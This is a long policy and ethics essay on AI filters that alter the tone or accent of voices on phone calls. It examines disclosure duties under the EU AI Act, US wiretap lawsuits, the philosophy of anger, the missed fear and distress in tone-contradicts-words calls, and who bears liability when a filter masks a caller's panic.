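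| Mark AI-altered content so that software can detect it | Vendor | Probably, if the filter changes meaning, style or intent |
| Tell people about emotion recognition | Deployer | Yes, if the filter infers emotion from the voice |
| Disclose deep fakes | Deployer | Possibly, if listeners would take the altered voice for the real one |

The marking duty covers real recordings that AI has altered as well as wholly artificial ones. It exempts assistive technology that lets disabled people communicate without changing their meaning. It also exempts standard editing and other minor changes, and the European Commission gives noise reduction and evening out loudness as examples. But editing stops being minor once it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". A filter that makes an angry person sound calm changes their style on purpose, so its vendor would struggle to claim the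 exemption for minor changes.

Live audio may go unmarked if three conditions hold: nobody records it, marking isn't technically feasible, and the people who hear it know that AI has altered it. A call centre that records the softened version would not meet the first condition. Even if the audio were marked, a person on the phone wouldn't learn anything from the mark, because it only has to be readable by software.

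The rule on deep fakes is more useful to listeners. A deep fake is AI-generated or altered content that resembles a real person, object or event and would falsely appear authentic, even if nobody intends to deceive. The European Commission says adjusting the volume and noise of a radio broadcast doesn't create a deep fake if the speakers' words and "way of speaking" stay the same. A tone filter keeps the words but changes the way of speaking, so its output could count as a deep fake if it sounds natural.

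This duty protects the people who hear the altered voice. That means the customer with accent conversion, but the worker with a filter like SoftVoice, since callers never hear their own softened voices. If the company has told its workers to expect softened voices, the workers may not mistake them for authentic ones. The audio may then not be a deep fake at all, in which case the rule does nothing for the caller.

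The duty to disclose emotion recognition covers the caller if the filter detects anger in the voice before softening it. It wouldn't cover a filter that applied the same rule to every voice without inferring emotion. Even where the duty applies, the Act doesn't require the company to explain why it is analysing emotion, so a notice saying "Software analyses the emotion in your voice" could comply without mentioning the softening. Callers might then think the software was helping the worker recognise their anger, when it was making that anger harder to hear.

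Disclosing emotion recognition doesn't make it lawful. Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints (about €676,000) for using AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls, including the speakers' emotions. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), reports that the bank had not clearly told customers about the analysis. The bank also breached the GDPR's rules on having a legal basis for using personal data and on people's right to object. It used the results to rate its staff as well, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

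The deployers' duties don't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so they mostly don't apply to private conversations. Someone who deepened their own voice on an emergency call would not have to disclose it under the Act. The duty to label AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, so it doesn't apply to a softened message between separated parents. The vendor of the rewriting tool may still have to mark its output if the changes go beyond minor editing.

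### The ban on reading workers' emotions

The AI Act goes further in the workplace. It bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The law firm Freshfields attributes it partly to the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The same imbalance is a problem when consent is a condition of employment, and the ban has no exception for workers who agree.

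The EU AI Act bans call centres from using voice recognition to track their employees' emotions, such as anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking customers' emotions, according to Commission examples reported in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. A filter may therefore detect a customer's anger and soften it, subject to the Act's other rules. A filter that detected irritation in an employee's voice and added warmth in response would probably be illegal. The ban wouldn't apply to a filter that added the same slight smile to the employee's voice all day, because it wouldn't infer anything.

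The ban doesn't cover physical states such as fatigue, although a tired voice may be hard to distinguish from a bored one. It also doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, so a company that couldn't lawfully analyse the sound of a worker's voice might transcribe the call and analyse the words instead.

### American law on intercepting calls

In the United States, the closest rules come from wiretapping laws, which govern listening to and recording other people's calls. Federal law generally allows interception if one party to the call consents, but the California Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of all parties. IAPP's *Dressing old laws in class action suits* explains that even under federal law, one party's consent is not enough if the interception is meant to commit a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy.

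Most of the recent disputes concern AI that transcribes or analyses calls. They are at an early stage, so the courts have mainly decided whether customers may sue, not whether the companies broke the law.

In *Valencia v. Invoca*, customers alleged that an AI vendor had analysed their calls to another company, including for sentiment, without their knowledge. A federal court in California let the case proceed in November 2025. In *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, Farley and Saladrigas (2026) report that judges disagree about whether a vendor counts as an eavesdropper only if it uses the data for its own purposes. The *Valencia* court held that being able to do so was enough. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that in August 2025 another Californian court allowed a similar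 claim over AI that took calls to Domino's.

If other courts follow this reasoning, where a voice filter runs could matter a great deal. A filter that sends callers' voices to the vendor's servers gives the vendor a chance to use the audio. Using a filter that runs entirely on the call centre's computers and sends nothing to the vendor would be much harder to describe as eavesdropping.

Courts have also ruled for companies. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim in January 2026 over AI that analysed calls to dental clinics. Cahoy (2026), in *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, explains that federal wiretap law exempts communication services acting in the ordinary course of their business, and the court considered the AI analysis part of the service. A phone company with a tone filter built into its network might make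 the same argument. In *Lien v. Talkdesk*, a federal court in California found that calls to clothing shops about things like opening hours were not private enough to support a lawsuit, according to Inside Class Actions' *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (2025). An angry call about a debt or an illness might be private enough to support one.

Several plaintiffs say they heard a recorded notice that didn't disclose how their calls would be analysed. Fisher Phillips' *AI Call Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up* describes a caller who knew that the company might monitor or record her call for quality purposes. She says nobody told her that an outside vendor, Cresta, would analyse it with AI and use it to improve its own products. Walmart's notice mentions recording callers' voices for purposes including fraud prevention, but customers in an Illinois lawsuit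 described in TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* allege that the company also created voiceprints that could identify them and tracked their emotions. Farley and Saladrigas warn companies that a standard recording notice may not be enough when an outside vendor analyses the call live.

*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) explains how two lawsuits from July 2026 extend these claims. One concerns Granola, an AI notetaker that a participant can run in an online meeting without the others seeing it. The woman suing had never used Granola or accepted its terms. She is in a similar position to someone whose conversation partner secretly uses a tone filter. The other, against SoundHound, relies on a California rule that covers recordings of mobile and cordless calls even when the conversation isn't confidential. That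 could make it easier for callers to sue over routine complaint calls.

None of these cases is about changing how a voice sounds. Sanas has sued its rival Krisp over accent software, but that dispute is about who owns the technology, according to CX Today's *Sanas Files a Lawsuit Against Krisp, Claims "Theft of Intellectual Property"*. Wiretapping laws fit alteration imperfectly because they protect callers from unwanted listeners and recordings, and a filter can mislead people without either. A company could get everyone's consent to recording and analysis, then soften their voices without telling them. The FCC's proposed call-centre rules would not fill this gap either.

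### Notices, indicators, switches and originals

Even where the law doesn't require it, a company could tell people about a filter and give them some control over it. Four designs cover different parts of this.

| Design | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | People know about the filter before they rely on the sound | It can't show which remarks the software changed |
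| Live indicator | The listener knows when the filter is acting | A caller on an ordinary phone has no screen to see it on |
| Off switch | People can refuse or withdraw | One person's choice can remove another's protection |
| Original audio | People can check what the software changed | Someone has to record and store the call |

The European Commission gives advice on notices for AI systems that talk to people, and much of it would suit tone filters. For phone calls, it recommends a spoken statement at the start, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A distinctive tone can help but isn't enough by itself, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions or a description of the technology that leaves out what it does for the person using it. By that standard, "we use AI to improve your call" would be a poor notice for a filter that makes callers sound less angry.

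Too many warnings can also fail, because people learn to ignore them. The European Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases but expects reminders where the risk of misleading people is higher, such as in complaints handling. Companies are also most likely to soften voices on complaint lines. An indicator on the worker's screen could remind them without interrupting the call. It would be most informative if it lit up only when the filter made a substantial change, since workers would soon stop noticing a light that was always on.

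Off switches are harder to design because the two people may want different things. For accent conversion and added smiles, the worker should have the switch, since the software changes the worker's voice. If an angry caller could switch off the filter on their own voice, the worker would have to listen to the shouting again. The company could reduce this conflict by keeping a simple limit on loudness when the filter is off and letting the worker end the call. Alternatively, it could leave the filter on and display the caller's anger on the worker's screen. The caller would lose control over how they sound, but the worker could still learn that they were angry if the software judged the anger correctly.

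A new Californian law will require large companies, from 1 January 2027, to try to connect customers who ask for a human instead of a chatbot within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law's definition of chatbots covers AI that gives human-like answers, according to Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026), so it probably excludes a filter on a human worker's voice. A similar right to an unaltered voice would be cheaper for companies to provide than the right to a human, because the worker is already on the line. But workers would lose the filter's protection from shouting or from prejudice about their accents.

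Access to the original audio helps the listener most. A worker who suspected that the software had hidden something could press a key and replay the caller's last ten seconds unaltered. Keeping the original after the call would help settle disputes but also mean storing more of people's voices. In California, keeping this recording could require the consent of everyone on the call, even if altering the call without storing it did not.

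Callers already know how they spoke, so they learn little from the original audio. To find out how the software changed their complaint, they would need to hear the version the worker heard. A company that wanted both the caller and the worker to be able to check what was changed would have to keep both versions.

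## What is lost when anger or fear is not heard

When a caller's tone contradicts their words, a listener who has only the words can badly misjudge the call. When a 911 call drops and the dispatcher calls back, the caller may be crying while saying that everything is fine. A bank customer may approve a transfer in a frightened voice because somebody is threatening them. People also say yes so sarcastically that they clearly mean no.

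### Calls in which tone contradicts the words

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) uses short phone calls built around these three cases. It tests AI agents that handle calls themselves, not filters between two people, but its recordings also show how much tone can convey. For each case, speech software produced the same opening words in two ways, one neutral and one crying, frightened or sarcastic. Five people judged how the speaker sounded without knowing what the researchers intended. A language model answered the same question 20 times from the written words alone.

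| Call | What the caller says | How the caller sounds | Listeners who noticed | Text-only answers that detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 callback | The call was an accident and everything is fine | Crying | 5 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Bank check on an $8,400 transfer | The transfer is authorised and should go through | Frightened | 5 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Request to volunteer | The caller would love to help | Sarcastic | 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 |

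The synthetic voices may have been more expressive than those of many real callers. The listeners also reported distress, fear or sarcasm in 4 of their 15 judgments of the neutral versions, so tone can raise false alarms. But the model detected no sign of trouble in the words of the emergency and bank calls, so the listeners' evidence came from the voice.

The AI agents mostly acted as if they had only the callers' words and not their tone of voice. Four commercial systems each handled every call five times. They ended every callback with the crying person as if it were routine, signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time, and approved the frightened caller's transfer 19 times out of 20. Under guidance that Bartelds and colleagues cite, a dispatcher should have someone check that the caller is safe, and a bank should refer the transfer to appropriate staff.

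A bank worker listening through a filter that calmed frightened voices could easily make the same mistake, and would be less to blame than the agents, who received the original sound. A manager who later read the transcript or played back the softened call would probably find nothing wrong. SoftBank designed SoftVoice for aggressive callers, but frightened people can also speak in a high, fast voice, so a filter may soften some of their voices by mistake.

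### Anger as a claim that someone has done wrong

A frightened voice is evidence of danger, and an angry voice is evidence that the speaker thinks someone has wronged them. An angry speaker usually wants the listener to recognise this.

In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) says that if a friend betrays you, being disappointed means wishing the friend hadn't done it, while being angry means thinking the friend shouldn't have. Anger is apt, or fitting, when someone has done wrong, the angry person knows about it and is angry for that reason, and the anger is in proportion to the wrong. A lifelong fury over a white lie about your cooking is out of proportion.

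Anger can be apt even when it makes things worse. Srinivasan compares anger to appreciating something beautiful, which is worth more than just knowing it is beautiful. People also express anger to mark a wrong publicly and call on others to share their disapproval. They don't necessarily want revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may only want the friend to understand the hurt.

This kind of communication needs the listener's cooperation, which the philosopher Marilyn Frye called uptake in her 1983 essay "A Note on Anger". Whitney's *Anger Gaslighting and Affective Injustice* develops Frye's example of someone who walks off with your hammer while you are using it. When you angrily demand it back, you claim that your project matters and that the other person should take it into account. They can give your anger uptake without returning the hammer, for example by replying that they need it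 more urgently to shutter their windows before a hurricane. But if they only try to calm you down, or tell you that you're cute when you're mad, they refuse your anger uptake, because they are responding to your mood and not to your demand.

Srinivasan and Whitney both connect anger to affective injustice, or injustice concerning people's emotions. For Srinivasan, it occurs when victims of injustice have to choose between being aptly angry and improving their situation, because other people will hold the anger against them. Whitney looks for it in patterns across society, where listeners regularly take the anger of some groups seriously and refuse to do so for others. A person's anger can then lose its power to direct other people's attention, which Whitney calls "anger muting". A tone filter could have this effect even if the worker is willing to listen.

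Other philosophers think anger deserves much less respect. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse*, describes Martha Nussbaum's view that anger has no value in itself and only makes injustices worse. Nussbaum makes an exception for "Transition-Anger", which is closer to compassionate hope and aims to improve things, and advises angry people to move to it as quickly as they can. Roux replies that this advice is itself an affective injustice. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that accurate judgments of wrongdoing are justified up to a point, but denies that this is enough to defend anger.

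### Whether softening a justified complaint wrongs the caller

Suppose an electricity company cuts off a customer's power by mistake, then breaks two promises to restore it. On her third call, after three days without power, she shouts. A filter softens her voice, so the worker doesn't hear her anger and pleasantly books another visit.

The customer could argue that the company has wronged her a second time. Her anger is justified, and its sound is part of her complaint. The company caused the problem, so it owes her a hearing. By softening her voice without asking her, it has kept the worker from hearing the complaint as she made it.

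Her anger does seem apt, since the company broke two promises about something she badly needed. Many complaints give less reason for anger. If a storm had brought down the power lines and the company was repairing them as fast as it could, she would have reason to be upset but not to blame anyone. If Nussbaum is right, even the customer who was promised help twice loses nothing of value when nobody hears her anger. But the worker still loses evidence of how urgent the problem is, which is a practical reason to let the worker know about the anger whether or not Nussbaum is right.

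Not every softened complaint is an affective injustice. Srinivasan is mainly concerned with victims of systematic oppression, and Whitney with how society treats whole groups. An ordinary billing complaint usually involves neither. The idea fits better if, for example, a customer complains that the company cuts off poor neighbourhoods first, and she has heard for years that people like her are always angry.

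### Whether the words are enough

SoftBank says its software avoids "censoring the content of complaints", which is a fair reply to the objection that the filter hides the complaint altogether. The worker still hears, for example, that the power has been off for three days and that this is the customer's third call, and a good worker could infer that the customer is furious.

Frye would say that telling someone angrily that they have wronged you is different from telling them calmly, because an angry speaker tries to change what the listener pays attention to. The difference matters most for callers who can't easily put their complaint into words, perhaps because they are speaking a second language. Whitney makes a similar point about people who know something is wrong before they have words for it, as women did before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

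An experiment on recorded stories gives some idea of what listeners lose when they hear the words in a different voice. Kang, Hughes and Roy (2024), in *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue*, wanted to let people share personal stories about their communities anonymously. They made two versions of each of ten real stories, on subjects such as police brutality and homelessness. One version used voice conversion to replace the speaker's vocal identity while keeping the rhythm, intonation and accent. The other used synthetic speech generated from a transcript, which lost the speaker's delivery.

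Each of 1,500 people heard one version of one story and answered 20 questions about their empathy for and trust in the speaker. The researchers told half the listeners that software had altered the voice. The table shows how many answers differed significantly from those of people who heard the original voice.

| Version | Listeners not told of any alteration | Listeners told of an alteration |
|---|---|---|
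| New voice, original delivery | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Synthetic speech from a transcript | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Changing the speaker's identity had little effect, since with 20 questions about one difference would be likely to appear by chance. Synthetic speech made the speaker seem less emotional, authentic and trustworthy. One listener thought the story was mostly made up because the voice had so little emotion. This is worrying for customers who need a worker to believe their complaints.

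A tone filter would probably do less damage than these synthetic versions, which also left out pauses and filler words, averaged 61 seconds instead of 90, and sometimes changed the speaker's accent. The listeners were hearing recorded stories, not complaints from people shouting at them. Roy also leads, unpaid, the nonprofit that runs the dialogue platform, although it has no obvious interest in making synthetic speech look bad. The experiment shows that the same words can lose some of their effect in another voice, but not how much an angry caller's words would lose in a calmer one.

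Listeners who were told that software had altered the voice rated the synthetic versions as more emotional and trustworthy than other listeners did, perhaps because they paid more attention to the story. Similarly, a worker who knows that the company softens voices may be less likely to take a calm voice as a sign that the problem is minor.

Kang and colleagues also asked 21 people to listen to altered versions of stories they had told about their own workplace. They felt that the converted voice conveyed their emotions better than the synthetic one and would do more to let others hear their story. With either altered voice, they were willing to share the story with an average of 4.95 out of six groups, including managers and other people with power over them, compared with 2.95 in their own voice. People may therefore welcome an altered voice when it protects them. But the version they preferred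 hid their identity while preserving their emotions, unlike SoftVoice, which changes how callers seem to feel and leaves them recognisable.

### What an angry caller can ask of a worker

The customer whose power is out has a claim against the company, but a worker has to listen to her shouting. That worker didn't cut off her power and may have no authority to send an engineer sooner. The customer can reasonably expect the company to find out how angry she is without expecting the worker to endure the full sound of it.

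The customer has even less claim to be heard when she is abusive. Whitney thinks it is usually right to refuse uptake to anger that isn't apt. Whitney also doubts that people are always owed uptake when their anger is apt, because giving it takes effort and listeners have limited energy. A worker near the end of a shift may have little left. If the customer starts insulting the worker, her complaint against the company is still justified, but the insults are not part of it. Softening the insults takes away nothing she was entitled to, as long as the complaint gets through.

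A calmer worker might also listen better, since people who feel under attack tend to defend themselves, and the KAIST listeners found flattened aggressive voices less stressful. But the experiment didn't test whether listeners solved problems any better. A more relaxed worker might instead see less need to hurry. The emergency-call experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because a change in the caller's voice affected how urgent the doctors thought the case was.

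The writer Audre Lorde, whom Whitney quotes, described speaking angrily at a conference and hearing a white woman reply, "don't say it too harshly or I cannot hear you". Srinivasan objects to such advice because it makes the injured person responsible for how others respond to their anger. Srinivasan also doubts that people can always feel angry without sounding it, since for many people raising their voice is part of being angry. A filter avoids this problem because the caller can still be angry at what the company did and shout about it, but her anger then does little to make the worker share her view.

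Some callers could be better off if their anger is not heard, because listeners already treat angry people unequally. Whitney describes a 2015 study in which arguing angrily made men more persuasive and women less so. In another study, people tended to attribute a man's anger to his situation and a woman's to her being emotional. Whitney adds that looking at gender alone hides the effect of race, citing Barack Obama, who could not expect the public to accept his anger as it accepted anger from white male politicians.

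If a worker would dismiss an angry woman as hysterical, a filter might get her electricity restored sooner. It would reduce the conflict that Srinivasan describes, because she could be angry without being penalized for it. But the worker would still be prejudiced, and her anger would still go unrecognized. She might prefer the filter anyway, which is a reason to let her choose it. The filter could also be biased if it classified some groups' ordinary voices as aggressive and softened them more often. A company could check for this by comparing how often the filter softens the voices of callers from different groups who have similar complaints.

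### When harassment and complaint are hard to tell apart

As the SoftBank official in Asia News Network's report pointed out, harassment and legitimate complaints are often hard to tell apart, so a company shouldn't hang up on everyone who shouts. But the same difficulty means the company will also soften complaints from people who have every right to be angry. This is a reason to let the words through, but it also makes removing the anger harder to justify.

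A filter that softens aggressive-sounding voices may act more often on frustrated customers with legitimate complaints than on harassers. SoftBank's *Our Approach to Customer Harassment* describes verbal abuse and excessive demands as "very rare". Ordinary anger about a bill or a broken promise is probably much more common.

It may also be impossible to remove only the upsetting part of a justified complaint. The customer's call is upsetting partly because the company has left her family without power for three days, and a worker who cares about customers should find that somewhat upsetting. The distress becomes a problem when it exceeds what the worker needs to take her seriously, or when the worker has to feel it dozens of times a day. This supports reducing the anger but not removing it entirely.

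The company can lose information too. If 40 callers in a week shout about the same failed repair, managers can learn something from their anger that they might not learn from 40 polite entries in a complaints database. Managers could keep this information by counting how often the filter acts on calls about each problem, without making anyone listen to the shouting.

### Keeping part of the signal

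SoftBank's 2024 design left a little anger audible, so the worker can still hear which words the customer says most angrily, and whether the customer is angrier about the power cut or the broken promises. How much information remains depends on how the anger is reduced. Suppose one caller's anger is 4 out of 10 and another's is 8. A filter that limits all anger to 3 makes them sound equally angry. One that halves it brings them to 2 and 4, so the worker can still tell who is angrier, but may underestimate both callers' anger unless they know the filter halves it.

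A label on the worker's screen can protect the worker more completely, and people seem to like such labels in principle. In *Speejis*, a small study by Aslan, Griggio and colleagues (2025), software added emojis and colours to recorded voice messages to show the speaker's emotions. All 12 participants said they would use it, but they rated the labelled messages as less dependable than ordinary ones. The software marked one participant as sad because their voice fell at the end of sentences, which was how they normally spoke. Another worried that it might misread someone who laughed nervously through a sad message. Several wanted to be able to correct the labels, and some valued the ambiguity that a label removes.

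People in that study could still play the original message and judge for themselves, but a worker on a filtered call may have only a wrong label to judge by.

Even a correct label may not amount to uptake. "Caller angry" describes the customer's mood but not its cause, and Whitney points out that a reply such as "I can see that you're very upset" can be sincere and still ignore what the person is upset about. A label would be more useful if it marked the words the caller said most angrily. If the screen highlighted "you promised me on Monday", for example, the worker would know what to address first. This may be technically possible, since the software that Aslan and colleagues built already analyses messages in half-second pieces.

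Neither remedy handles fear well. A slightly frightened voice may not be enough to make a bank worker stop a transfer, and a worker in a hurry may miss a label. Passing fear through unaltered would be safer, particularly since a frightened voice doesn't usually hurt the listener as shouting does. But software can't reliably recognise real fear, so the company has to decide which mistakes it would rather make.

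Suppose that softening a frightened caller's voice does 50 times as much harm as letting an angry caller through unsoftened. The filter should act only when the estimated chance that the caller is frightened is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the estimate is often higher than that for angry callers, the filter will leave many angry voices unchanged and protect workers less. A company could avoid some of this trade-off by switching the filter off for calls where hearing fear matters most, such as checks on large transfers, and keeping it on for routine complaints.

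## Who is responsible when an altered call goes wrong

Dana, an invented caller, rings a pharmacy chain's helpline one evening and says, "I took the new tablets and I don't feel right." Her voice is high and fast with panic. The pharmacy uses software to protect its staff from shouting customers, and the software misclassifies her fear as aggression and makes her voice sound calmer. The pharmacy's instructions tell workers to transfer anyone who sounds distressed to a pharmacist at once. Dana sounds only mildly concerned, so the worker books her a call for the next morning. Her allergic reaction gets worse overnight, and the delay in treating it leaves her with a lasting injury.

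Companies already alter voices on calls where mistakes could be serious. Sanas has published customer statements that describe accent conversion in Teleperformance's healthcare work in the Philippines and among debt collectors at the finance company SoFi. That software changes the worker's voice, so a customer is more likely to mishear a dose or payment date than a worker is to miss panic in the customer's voice.

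### What each party knew and could have changed

| Party | What they knew | What they did not know | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How often the software confused fear with anger, if it had tested this | That Dana called, or what happened to her | The software, its default settings and its warnings to buyers |
| Pharmacy (deployer) | That frightened people ring the helpline, and that workers listen for distress | That the software had softened this call, unless it was checking | Whether to use the filter on this line, and what workers must ask |
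| Worker | Dana's words, and perhaps that there was a filter | That she sounded panicked | Their questions, and the decision to book a call |
| Phone network | Which numbers were connected, and when | That anyone altered the call | Nothing relevant, since it delivered her real voice |
| Dana | How frightened she was | That the worker heard a calm voice | Her words, if she had known her tone would not get through |

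In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". Several people contribute to a bad outcome, and each can reasonably blame someone else. Here, the worker never heard the panic, the vendor did not choose to put the filter on a medical line, and the pharmacy did not write the software that misjudged Dana's voice.

The mistake is also hard to discover. Dana will probably think the worker was careless and complain about the wrong person. If the pharmacy reviews a recording of the softened call, it will hear a calm customer. The vendor may never learn of the injury, and would then have no reason to correct the software.

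Even so, not knowing is a weak excuse for anyone who could easily have found out. The pharmacy could have played recordings of frightened callers through the filter before installing it. Only the pharmacy knew both who rang the helpline and how its workers picked out urgent calls, and it could have left the filter off that line with little trouble. It is therefore the most responsible for Dana's injury. The vendor shares the blame if it sold the filter for medical calls without testing it on fear, or kept poor results to itself.

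Vendors could hardly claim not to know that tone matters. In a talk published by TelecomTV as *Presentations from Sanas & Mavenir* (Daniels, 2026), Sanas's technical co-founder, Shawn Zhang, said speech is more than words because "It is how we say it".

### Whether the worker should answer for it

The pharmacy might blame the worker, who decided to book a call. Dana's words alone were a warning, and a careful worker might have asked which tablets she had taken and whether she was having trouble breathing, however calm she sounded.

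This argument covers only what the worker could have learned from the sound they heard. If Dana had said "I can't breathe", the filter would have left those words intact, and the worker would be at fault for putting her off until morning. If the worker had ignored an alert that the software was softening Dana's voice, they would share the blame. But if the pharmacy gave workers two minutes per call and relied on tone to identify the urgent ones, this worker did the job as the pharmacy designed it.

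Telling workers about the filter does not make them responsible for its mistakes either. They still can't tell which callers sound calm only because of the filter, and they can't transfer every caller to a pharmacist.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Call-centre workers are easy to blame because their names are on the call and managers can discipline them quickly.

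### The records needed to reconstruct the call

An investigator would need five things to find out what happened:

- **The original audio**, to hear whether Dana sounded panicked.
- **The delivered audio**, to hear what the worker heard.
- **The settings**, including the software version, how strongly it softened voices and who chose that strength.
- **The time of each alteration**, with the software's estimate of the caller's emotion at that moment.
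- **What the worker's screen showed**, including any alert.

The settings have to be saved for each call because they can change without the worker doing anything. Krisp's release notes for its call-centre software describe accent conversion that turns on for English calls and off for others, depending on how the company routes them.

An investigator with both versions of the audio could also estimate how likely it is that the softening changed the worker's decision. Suppose 100 workers hear Dana's original voice and 70 transfer her, while another 100 hear the softened voice and only 30 do. Failures to transfer her rise from 30 to 70, so the filter causes about 40 of the 70, or 57%, assuming that softening never helps a worker notice distress. Civil courts commonly ask whether something more likely than not caused an injury, and 57% would narrowly meet that standard. If only 50 workers had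 transferred her after hearing the original, the figure would be 20 out of 70, or 29%, and the worker would probably have made the same decision without the filter.

Storing a second version is cheap. Ordinary telephone audio takes up about 0.48 megabytes a minute, so a call centre handling 10,000 six-minute calls a day would need another 29 gigabytes a day. The greater drawback is the loss of privacy, which the company could limit by keeping both versions only when the software changed the call substantially, and deleting them after a fixed period.

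Many companies already record calls, but their recorders may capture only one version.

| Where the software runs | What a recorder on the company's phone system captures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| On the worker's computer, changing the caller's voice | The caller's original voice | What the worker heard |
| On the worker's computer, changing the worker's voice | The converted voice | What the worker said |
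| In the phone network, before the call arrives | The altered voice | The caller's original voice |

Krisp's newer product works in the first of these positions, converting incoming speech on the listener's own device, according to SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026). If Dana's pharmacy filtered tone this way, a manager could play the recording, hear obvious panic and conclude that the worker had ignored it. The recording would be genuine, but the worker would never have heard the panic in it.

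### Which version the recording rules require

Rules for American 911 centres require them to record calls but differ greatly on how long they must keep the recordings. Iowa centres must record every 911 call and keep the recording for at least a year (Iowa Legislature, 2026). In New Jersey, the minimum is 31 days (New Jersey Administrative Code, *PSAP* section on recordkeeping). If Dana had called 911 in New Jersey and found a lawyer two months later, the recording might already be gone.

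The Ohio Administrative Code rule *Logging/recording* (2026), which took effect in May 2026, also requires centres to let call-takers play back recent calls instantly. When a tone filter has softened a caller's voice, playback could prevent an injury, but only if it used the original audio, since the softened version would mislead the call-taker again.

None of these requirements specifies which version to keep. NIEM's *NENA Logging Services*, which describes a standard for newer 911 systems, comes closest. It calls for recording to begin "at the earliest point possible", which would favour the caller's original voice if the filter ran inside the 911 centre.

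Britain's rules are more detailed in finance. The FCA's *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications* requires investment firms to take all reasonable steps to record calls about certain investment activities. Firms must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and give clients a copy on request. They must also ensure that the recordings are accurate and complete, and store them in a format that prevents anyone from altering or deleting "the original record".

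"Original" here describes the recording, and the rule does not cover sound that software alters before it is recorded. A firm could therefore keep a protected copy of a softened voice, though the duty of accuracy gives the regulator some basis for objecting. A separate FCA rule, for certain records about insurance-based investments, is a better model because it requires that the regulator be able to identify any change and see what the record contained before it. Applying that rule to calls would mean keeping both the unaltered and altered audio.

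Dana's pharmacy is neither a 911 centre nor an investment firm, so none of these rules would apply to her call.

### What vendors say they store

Vendors say that storing little data protects privacy. According to Sanas' *Data Security & Privacy* page, its software processes audio on the user's device and does not record calls, although the application sends licence and usage data to the company. Krisp says its customer accent conversion never stores raw audio or sends it through external servers.

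Sanas's other documents complicate this a little. The processing described in its *Data Processing Agreement* includes using anonymised recordings of workers' voices to refine its models, though those recordings may come from separate sessions rather than live calls. Its privacy policy also lists voice inputs among the data Sanas may collect from users of its translation app.

SoftVoice records calls, but SoftBank's announcement doesn't specify whether it records the original or the altered audio. A vendor that stores no audio protects callers from misuse of stored recordings, but it has nothing to show an investigator, so the pharmacy would have to keep the evidence itself.

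### What the law requires of the companies

Contracts can move much of the cost from the vendor to the deployer. Sanas's *Master Software and Services Agreement* requires the customer to cover Sanas's losses from third-party claims arising from the customer's use of the software. Sanas covers the customer only for intellectual property claims. It provides the software "as-is", apart from a limited warranty that the software will broadly match its specifications, and caps its liability at the fees from the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a customer's order form can change the terms.

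Suppose Dana's pharmacy had signed the same terms with its vendor and paid $300,000 a year. If Dana won $2 million from the vendor, the vendor could ask the pharmacy to reimburse it, though a court might refuse if the vendor's own negligence caused the injury. If she won the money from the pharmacy instead, the pharmacy could normally recover no more than $300,000 from the vendor, and perhaps nothing, because the contract excludes indirect losses. Dana has not signed the contract, so it does not limit what she can claim.

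**Product liability** lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Dana would have to prove that the filter was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If her claim was plausible, a court could order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the vendor refused. The vendor would only have to disclose evidence it had, so the court could not penalise it for failing to produce audio it never stored. The court could still presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and Dana showed that a defect was likely.

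American law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot app. A federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. Dana could make a similar argument about the design of a voice filter.

**Consumer protection** law in the United States bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Dana could not avoid a filter she did not know about. The pharmacy would argue that the filter protects its workers, but that is not obviously a benefit to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this ban, so Dana would have to sue under another law, usually a state one.

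**Employment law** usually makes an employer liable when a worker carelessly injures someone while doing their job. If this worker was careful, the pharmacy would not be liable on that basis, and Dana would have to show that the pharmacy itself was careless in putting the filter on a medical line. In Japan, Article 715 of the Civil Code lets an employer that has paid for a worker's mistake seek reimbursement from the worker, but the Supreme Court has limited this to a fair share. It would be hard to call any share fair when the worker missed panic that the employer's software had removed.

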